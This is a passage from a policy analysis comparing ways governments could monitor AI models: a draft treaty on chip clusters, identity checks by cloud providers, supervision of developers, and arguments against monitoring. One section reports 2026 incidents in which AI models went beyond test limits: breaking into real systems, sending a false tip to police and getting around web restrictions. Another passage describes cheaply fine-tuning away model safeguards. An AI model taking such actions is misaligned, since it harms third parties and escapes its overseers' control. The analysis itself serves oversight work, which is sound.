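MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have also drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join. The existing treaty on nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence must not allow even one such failure, which they compare to a mass nuclear exchange.

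The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the EU's presumption. It also bans using more than 10²³ operations to further train a finished model. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for checkpoints and the final model.

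Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that 16 H100s have in total, would have to be at a declared site. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days of the treaty's start, listing their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor how operators used the chips. If the inspectors could not establish that the use was allowed, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

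Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit with training in mind. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one, and it would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But the limit leaves room for a lot of inference, since 16 unmonitored H100s can hold 16 copies of a 60-gigabyte model.

This gap is partly deliberate. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using those models but can prevent large amounts of further training. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. If someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, they write, governments would have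 to control inference too, by more invasive means. Models have improved since then, so that judgement needs rechecking before anyone relies on the draft. Like Shavit, MIRI's researchers mainly hope to act early enough that governments never have to search for copies.

Better training methods would also erode the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the size of an unmonitored cluster would have to fall at the same rate:

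16 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 0.2 H100s after four years

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would have fallen to about one home computer. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers. The draft instead restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, which makes it far broader than a plan to inspect data centres.

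MIRI's writers disagree about whether to begin with smaller steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against them, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. The *Summary* describes a gradual route in which both countries first track their own chips and research, then notify each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist.

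### Which parts need a catastrophe or a rival

The demand for a complete list of copies, like most of the case for confining weights, depends on the claim that one copy could be catastrophic. If harm grows with the number of copies, a government can tolerate missing a few, and the large-scale checks that Baker and colleagues describe may be enough. How many copies it takes to cause serious harm depends largely on the type of harm. A disinformation campaign may need many, while a user seeking help with a pathogen might need only one.

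Scher and colleagues cite surveys of experts to support their fears. In one from 2023, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This result is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it concerns AI as a whole and does not show that one unmonitored copy of a particular model could cause such an outcome.

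Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that an authoritarian state could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power even more. This argument assumes superintelligence, so a regulator worried about a model that is merely good at hacking cannot use it and would have to justify each power by the harm it prevents. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards such as exempting small clusters and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

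The most elaborate monitoring proposals respond to distrust between rival states. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of chips because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. Cankaya assumes that each government may have tampered with the chips its own companies make, so each side must check the results on hardware it trusts. Honest errors are also dangerous, because a random hardware fault can make a fingerprint fail to match, just as cheating can. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on such ambiguous evidence.

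A domestic regulator has easier options. Shavit points out that it can require companies to keep records, as financial regulators do, and seek civil or criminal penalties against those that break the rules. It could ask developers to report new models, list the sites that store the weights and hand over hash commitments, and then inspect a few sites without notice. A company that lied would risk prosecution, and its own commitments could be used as evidence. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring data centres, without tracking every chip, may be enough in less adversarial settings such as domestic regulation. Requiring approval before developers use a model internally could also work without a treaty, but it would delay their research.

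With these measures, a government would know much more than it does now about the companies that cooperate. The measures would not cover thieves, anonymous users of downloaded weights or developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

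## The case for monitoring through cloud providers

A government would have to build an inspectorate to inspect AI data centres directly. Cloud companies already know who rents their machines and for how long, because they bill customers for that use. Supporters of monitoring through these companies want them to check large customers and keep records. The government would receive only limited reports, or ask about specific cases.

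*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for monitoring through cloud providers. It compares cloud companies with airlines, which the law requires to verify passengers' identities and to refuse to board some of them. Cloud companies would have similar duties, but only for customers who use enough computing power to develop or run the most capable models. The proposal doesn't cover companies that sell access to a ready-made model through an API, although Heim and colleagues think the same duties could help there too.

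### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a cloud company. Most of their examples concern training, but each role is also useful once a model is finished.

As a securer, a cloud company helps protect the machines that hold the weights. It secures the building, firmware and network, while the customer decides which of its own staff can log in. Heim and colleagues think good practice by both stops most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. A finished model needs this protection at every site that runs it, for as long as it is in service.

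As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who rented which chips, where and when. If investigators traced a cyberattack to a particular cluster, they could use these records to find the customer's name. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would leave the records with the provider until it found a violation or received a legal demand such as a warrant.

As a verifier, a cloud provider checks customers' identities and whether they use the machines as they declared. For example, it might notice that a customer who rented chips to serve a model seems to be training one. Heim and colleagues also suggest checking that a deployed model has any licence the law requires. This is much harder because, they say, the provider can't identify the model without looking at the customer's code or data.

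An enforcer cuts off customers who break the rules. Cloud companies can easily close an account, but they have the same difficulty singling out a model. If a customer ran ten models and one was forbidden, the company might have to stop all ten.

Microsoft acted as both verifier and enforcer in September 2025, when it disabled services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had been investigating allegations published by The Guardian. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as saying that Microsoft examined only its own business records, including financial statements and emails, and never the ministry's content. These records showed that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which was enough for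 Microsoft to act. However, Microsoft began the review only after journalists had identified the customer.

### Whom to check, and when

Egan and Heim (2023) work out the identity check in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The chip-hour warnings described earlier come from their scheme, and might be sent when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold measured in operations. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check loses access.

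The cloud provider checks the customer's registration, directors and owners, why it wants the computing power, and whether it will sublet any. The provider compares the answers with government registries and later watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It reports a customer to the government only if the customer matches a "high-risk" profile, and keeps all other records to itself. Warning signs could include being on a US sanctions or export control list, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models needed.

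*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which cloud companies log all access under verified identities and regulators inspect the logs and system configurations. Regulators would then see records of many customers who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

Egan and Heim designed their threshold for training and excluded inference. A running total of computation suits training because a training run ends, but a service that runs continuously will eventually pass any threshold, however harmless its model. For inference, a better trigger would be the number of chips a customer uses at once, since this limits how many copies of a model can run and how fast they can respond. The November 2026 export rule already uses this kind of measure, with a threshold of about 760 H100s.

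### What a cloud company knows without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues studied cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers. They found that companies already collect most of the information below for billing, maintenance or fraud prevention.

| Information | What it can show about a model in use | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, with false details or a front company |
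| Type, number and location of chips; hours rented | Where the model could be running and the most computing it could have used | Hardly |
| Network traffic between machines and with the outside | Which machines work together and whether they serve outside users | Yes, but usually at a cost in speed |
| Power use | How busy the chips are; perhaps whether they are training or serving | Yes, at a substantial cost |
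| Activity inside the chips, which only some companies record | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Yes, but usually at a cost in speed |

None of this shows the cloud company which model a customer is running, whether the customer has removed its safeguards, what scaffold surrounds it or what users ask it to do. To find out, the company would have to read the customer's code or data, which cloud companies promise not to do except to keep the machines working or comply with the law.

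Unusual patterns of use might still point to some kinds of misuse. For instance, a customer searching software for flaws may use a great deal of inference. Goemans and colleagues doubt this would reliably stand out, because legitimate customers may use just as much.

### An example: 1,000 chips for a month

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days to serve a model to its own customers. The cloud company can calculate the chip-hours from the bill, and the largest possible number of operations from the chips' top speed on 16-bit numbers:

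1,000 chips × 720 hours = 720,000 chip-hours

1,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the total would be about 10²⁴ operations. With a threshold of 10²⁵, Egan and Heim's first warning would come after almost five months. If the limit were instead on the number of chips in use at once, as in the export rule, the customer would exceed it on the first day.

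The customer could run up to 1,000 copies of a 60-gigabyte model, one per chip, or about 60 copies of a model that needs 16 chips per copy. The table shows what the cloud company could report and what would remain unknown.

| What the company could report | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|
| The customer's name, owners and stated purpose | Who the customer's own users are and what they do with the answers |
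| 1,000 H100s at a named data centre for 720 hours | Which model they ran and how many copies |
| At most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations | How many went on serving and how many on fine-tuning |
| Steady traffic with the internet, as one would expect from a service | Whether the model still had its safeguards, and what scaffold it worked in |
| The amount of data that left the data centre | Whether the data included a copy of the weights |

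The last row matters for tracking copies of a model. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each token takes up four bytes, the service sends out about 10 terabytes of answers in a month. Copying the weights of a 60-gigabyte model would add only 0.6 per cent to that, so the monthly total would not reveal the copying. A sudden burst of traffic might reveal it, if the company was looking for one.

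Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the cloud company's records are much more useful for following up a lead than for finding one. The government would probably never hear of this customer unless the customer matched a high-risk profile. But if an intelligence agency later traced an attack to the cluster, the company could supply the customer's name, the dates and the number of chips.

### What governments learn from banks

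Banks have done similar work for American law enforcement for decades. They file a suspicious activity report when they think a transaction may be criminal, and a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports that year.

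Investigators use the reports mostly in cases they have already opened. At least one report concerned the main suspect in 88.6 per cent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7 per cent began with a report. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, finds that the reports have lost value four years in a row.

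Suspicious activity reports, which rest on a bank's judgement, produce far more cases than currency reports, which are automatic. They made up less than a fifth of the two types combined but started 89 per cent of the tax investigations that began with either. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted about 167 million currency reports over ten years. It concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number that go unused, for example by changing the threshold, without making the reports less useful to law enforcement. Automatic reports on every cloud customer with 1,000 chips might also go unused.

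Suspicious activity reports are harder to copy from banking. A bank can see who paid whom and how much, and it knows what money laundering tends to look like. A cloud company sees only which chips a customer uses, for how long, and the network traffic, which together reveal little about what a model is being used for. Estimates of whether a workload is training or inference are also too unreliable to send to a regulator automatically.

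Case-by-case requests would carry over better to cloud companies. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement agencies can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people reasonably suspected of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025. The requests covered 6,883 people and companies and produced 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each name. Cloud companies could answer similar requests using only their records of customers' identities and rentals, but the government would first need a suspect.

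This approach also leaves most records with the companies, which has security advantages because a central database would need its own protection. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that the Treasury's inspector general had found that FinCEN broke several rules for protecting the data it collects.

Banks' record on compliance is less encouraging. Egan and Heim write that between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and many banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, though they expect a cloud scheme to cost much less because it would cover only a few very large customers. A threshold low enough to catch dangerous inference would cover many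 more customers.

### When the cloud company is not independent

Some developers, such as Google, own the data centres they build for their AI products, so no separate company checks them. Others have close financial ties to their cloud providers, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer in such a partnership have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress.

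They would apply the same duties to a company's use of its own computing, and add outside scrutiny and rewards for whistleblowers. Regulators might also license cloud companies, limit their partnerships with developers or inspect data centres directly. These are sensible precautions, but direct inspection removes the main attraction of the approach, which is that an independent company does the checking.

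The most capable models mostly come from developers in this position. Monitoring through cloud companies therefore works best for customers who have no stake in the cloud company and rent its machines to run an open-weight, licensed or stolen model.

### Customers who split their work, move abroad or encrypt it

Customers can also stay below a threshold by dividing their work. Bank customers do this with cash, which is called structuring. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult to do with training. If the threshold is slightly above the size of today's largest runs and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to split one run among more than ten cloud companies.

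This argument does not hold for inference, because each copy of a model can work alone. The customer with 1,000 chips could open 20 accounts of 50 chips each, under different names and with several cloud companies, and lose little speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that billing records fall short mainly because no one totals them across companies and they don't cover machines that customers own.

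Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies compare their customer lists. Private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. Banks already share information under the legal protection of section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act, and more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025. Cloud companies may need similar protection, since American antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell each other.

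Comparing lists fails if every account belongs to a different shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of companies' real owners would help. But according to GAO, lawsuits led two courts to pause the register's reporting deadlines in late 2024 and early 2025.

Ansari thinks the same duties could in principle apply to API providers when customers buy answers through an API. These providers already limit how fast each account can send requests, and they can suspend access. But Ansari notes that identity checks designed for a few large, long contracts would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

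Customers who dislike the checks may rent from providers in countries that do not require them. Egan and Heim concede that if the United States acted alone, it could drive business away and eventually lose the ability to monitor the customers it most wants to watch. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues add that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the checks. This would work only while those countries could not get comparable chips elsewhere, and it could hurt American chipmakers.

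Confidential computing would hide a customer's code and data from the cloud company, but the company would still see who the customer was and how many chips and hours it billed them for. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will eventually let customers prove specific facts, such as that they ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, finds that neither researchers nor regulators have yet specified a standard set of evidence to show which model and software processed the data. Until they do, a cloud company could confirm that a customer used a protected area of the chip but would have no agreed way to verify what ran inside it.

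## The case for overseeing the developer instead of the machines

Cloud companies know who rents a machine but rarely which model runs on it. Developers should know both, because they decide where to store their weights, which jobs to run and what their staff may use a model for. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models. Some researchers and advocacy groups therefore want governments to supervise the companies themselves, through mandatory disclosure, audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and protection for whistleblowers. Officials would examine records and question staff, and would not need to monitor chips or network traffic.

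### Why the company and not the model

AI laws usually apply to models above some threshold or to particular uses, such as screening job applicants. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying them to companies instead. Its sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

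One of their reasons is that the danger may not lie in any single model. Much of a system's ability comes from its scaffolding and the computing power used to run it, and models can be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that knows no secrets about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows some. A regulator testing each model separately might pass both, even though the agent could consult the weaker model. Other risks, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the security systems, don't come from a model's properties.

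Rules about models also need definitions that keep going out of date. A regulator using a compute threshold must decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. It must also decide how much fine-tuning or new scaffolding turns an old model into a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company regularly report any major new abilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose decisions likely to add a large new ability or a serious risk, but not routine changes to a scaffold.

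Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against applying a law only to models with proven dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

Proponents of overseeing developers compare AI companies with banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a pill rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A model behind an API resembles the financial product, because the developer can change its weights, safeguards or tools at any time. An open-weight model is more like the pill. Once people have downloaded it, supervising the developer gives officials no control over the copies.

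A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier become dangerous and spread widely. Strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be necessary but would threaten personal liberty, so Ball and Ramakrishnan put more emphasis on making critical infrastructure resilient. Their approach is therefore of little use for finding stolen or downloaded copies.

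They also leave open what the companies would have to do, listing possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

### What a model registry would record

A national register of the most capable models is a fairly light option. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each such model before public release and check the entry twice a year.

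The entry would record whether the model runs on the developer's own premises or in the cloud, and list any cloud companies used. It would give the total computing capacity of the clusters that train and run the model, note whether its weights are open, and describe how the developer protects them. McKernon and colleagues also suggest, less firmly, recording the number and makes of the chips.

They advise against listing where the hardware is. Such a list could help saboteurs and spies, developers would resist it, and governments do not always keep sensitive data safe. For example, hackers took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach discovered in 2015. An official reading the register would therefore learn which cloud company to ask about a model, but not which building it was in. Investigators who needed the location could get it from the cloud company's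 rental records.

Developers that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register. These checks could work well for commercial models. But a model that only its developer uses has no outside customers to check it, and the developer would not have to register it until it planned a public release.

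### Models that stay inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They recommend that developers decide who may use such a system and for what, set up two internal bodies to oversee its use, and share a description of its abilities and safeguards with government agencies before staff begin using it. Developers could adopt these recommendations without a new law.

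Duties on developers are hard to write into law, partly because a model's internal use may have no clear starting date. Kwon and Casper describe how staff can keep fine-tuning a model, connect it to more tools and make several variants, until they depend on a system that nobody formally deployed. California and New York have rules for models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. Regulators may also need information about a model to show that the law covers it, but can demand that information only if the law does cover it. Under New York's registration requirement, officials will know which large developers to ask, but not which internal models exist.

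Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a system does. A law could cover any system that does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still depend on the company to identify these systems. A limit on the total computing used for inference would be easier to check, but might also cover harmless systems.

### Regular filings and resident evaluators

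In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, again on the ground that a system's abilities do not come from the model alone. ARI published a fuller plan in August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It covers companies that have begun a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, and it applies equally to internal and public use.

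Each company would tell the government every quarter how much of its research and development AI had automated. It would also have to report any major change within four business days. The timetable comes from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the AI companies' reports would be confidential.

ARI wants the filings to be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work and the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. To calculate the first figure, a company would have to sort its workloads by purpose. The government would then learn something about the code running on the machines that a cloud company cannot work out from its billing records.

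ARI wants government teams to test the models and a standing group of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to inspect the company's safety practices. The two catch different failures. A test can show that a model has passed a danger threshold without the company responding, and an examiner can discover that the company never ran a test it had promised. Private auditors might take over some of this work later, but ARI finds that no healthy market for them exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which does not spell out the preparatory steps that its evaluations and audits depend on.

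Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for evaluators inside the laboratories. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Resident evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing that wait, because people outside the company would see little sign that a model was writing code for its successor.

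### How well developers know what their own models do

Supervision of this kind relies on developers knowing what their models are doing. Several incidents in 2026 put that to the test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

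Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in. It dated from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months without noticing it.

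The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If a person took one minute over each of the 9.2 million transcripts and worked 2,000 hours a year, the review would take about 77 years. Random sampling would not help much either. If each incident was in a single transcript, an inspector who drew a million at random from the full set would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the four:

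1 − (1 − 1/481)⁴ ≈ 0.008

A regulator would therefore need AI to search the logs, preferably a model from another company, so that Claude was not the only judge of its own conduct. The logs were good enough to reconstruct what had happened. It helped that Claude, according to Anthropic, never tried to hide evidence of its actions, but inspectors could not count on that with every model.

A second group of cases was less serious, but some involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies,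 but did not name them publicly. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Fortune identified one of the agencies as the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to the force's website on unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would shorten only the delay after discovery.

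A law limited to serious harm would probably not cover the false tip. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as actual harm to the government, independent experts and other participating developers. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, so a report on the first could have warned any other company using that partner's tests.

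Outside evaluators can also lose control of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment. Evaluators who keep their own records do not need the developer to tell them what a model did in their tests.

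The victim of a break-in may also have evidence. In July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that someone had hacked it, and about a week later OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked the site during a test. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that a member of Congress responded by seeking rules on containing models.

OpenAI had another containment failure in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A regulator could partly check such a pause against records of chip and electricity use, although these might show little change if the company had switched the chips to serving customers.

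OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system presumably needs an up-to-date list of jobs and the machines they run on. That list would be one of the most useful records a developer could show an inspector, who could test it by choosing a job without warning and timing the halt. The test would not reveal a job that someone had started outside the system.

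Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has added a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. If the company kept a log of these alerts, officials could start with that log instead of hundreds of millions of transcripts. In all these cases, developers could find out what their models had done once they knew where to look, but they did not always look in time.

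### What a company could leave out

In these incidents the companies disclosed what they found, but a regulator also has to plan for a company that does not. A developer could leave an internal model out of its filings or describe a risky use as routine research, and officials who receive only a summary might have nothing to compare it with. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims, but concludes that the state needs stronger means of assessment and enough information about serious incidents.

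Supporters of developer oversight would punish false reports. ARI proposes penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep required records, and would protect companies that correct honest mistakes. Kwon and Casper add the option of holding executives personally liable. Other proposals would use agencies that already police companies' statements. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents to the SEC if they matter to investors, which would probably exclude an incident such as a false tip that ended up in a spam folder. Large companies have a lot to lose if they are caught lying, but penalties deter them only if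 they think someone might find out.

The person who reports a violation may well be an employee. ARI proposes protecting whistleblowers by law and letting their reports trigger an inspection. California's law protects staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent in New York's act. An engineer who merely noticed an undeclared model might therefore have no special protection in either state. Good security can also make whistleblowing less likely. If a developer follows Stix and colleagues' advice to limit access to its most advanced systems, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

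Audits of logs depend less on anyone's courage. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was preparing transcripts for an outsider, so the prospect of an audit can improve a company's own searches. But an auditor who sees only the files a company selects can miss whatever the company overlooked or chose to hide. Resident evaluators could reduce this risk by searching the logs themselves, and daily hash commitments would guard against later tampering. If a company never logged a workload, an auditor would need evidence from a whistleblower, a cloud company's bills, checks on the hardware or some other source.

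## The case against government monitoring of models and code

Direct inspection, cloud companies' records and audits of developers would all give governments more information than they have now. Opponents of monitoring raise three objections. Some expect it to miss the people it is meant to catch. Others worry about what a government could do with a system that worked. Others would rather put the effort into making hospitals, power grids and software harder to attack. The first two objections can both be right, because a system that misses determined criminals may still record what everyone else does.

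### Why monitoring could miss its targets

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) concludes that well-funded attackers will have capable AI regardless of the rules. The paper is about restricting models, but its reasoning also applies to monitoring them, because inspectors who visit registered data centres will mostly find companies that follow the law.

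*AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of research on models that run on personal computers, shows how little money and computing the retraining takes. One team removed nearly all the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion weights for less than $200. Another needed only 100 examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 answer almost every unsafe request it had refused. The altered models did about as well as before on standard tests.

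The computers that run these models are also hard to identify. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each input, so the owner can keep many of the others in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a graphics card's memory. A register of advanced AI chips would not list such a computer.

Falling training costs would erode MIRI's 16-chip limit. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that they are also a problem for any attempt to keep a specific ability from criminals. A government that only wants to track the most advanced models can concentrate on the largest clusters, but one that wants to stop AI from helping novices hack a power grid has to watch smaller and smaller machines as costs fall. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Because soil naturally contains traces of uranium, inspectors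 would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land.

Governments already struggle to track physical goods. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them were as fast as an H100, that would be almost 600 times the amount at which the November 2026 export rule requires a licence:

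450,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 594

Copying a file across a border is easier still.

Companies that obey the law would bear the costs of monitoring. When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called the checks expensive, hard on small firms and ineffective against large-scale abuse.

### What partial coverage could still achieve

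A law can be useful even if some people break it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images although some people ignore the bans. MacCarthy wants the US government to review open-weight models for safety and ban those that fail. The government could enforce a ban against sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that rent out machines. The model would then be available only underground, alongside stolen credit cards and illegal weapons, where few companies or ordinary users would look for it.

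The evidence on whether such controls work is mixed. Hugging Face took down a model fine-tuned on a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, but *AI Goes Off the Grid* reports that people could still download it elsewhere. The removal probably put off people who were only curious and would not have stopped anyone who badly wanted the model. Cloud companies would also have trouble enforcing a ban, because they usually can't tell which model a customer runs on rented machines. MacCarthy accepts that American law doesn't easily reach data centres and developers abroad, and hopes for cooperation with China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

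Rescorla concedes that attackers limited to open-weight models must find their own computing power and will get slightly worse results. How much protection these limits provide depends on the attack. They could hold back a hacker who can't rent a large cluster, since models hack better when they can use more tokens, but not someone who wants a few answers about a pathogen.

The case against monitoring also depends on how much time monitoring could gain, which is still disputed. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, think that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, usually lag by six months to a year, and notes that the newest ones match the leaders on some tasks.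 Toner wrote in 2025 that an ability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip.

These estimates measure different gaps. The best open-weight models still need a data centre, so monitoring data centres could remain useful after a model's release until smaller models catch up. Defenders could do a lot if that takes two years, but six months would be too short for many hospitals to finish updating their software.

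### What a government could do with the information

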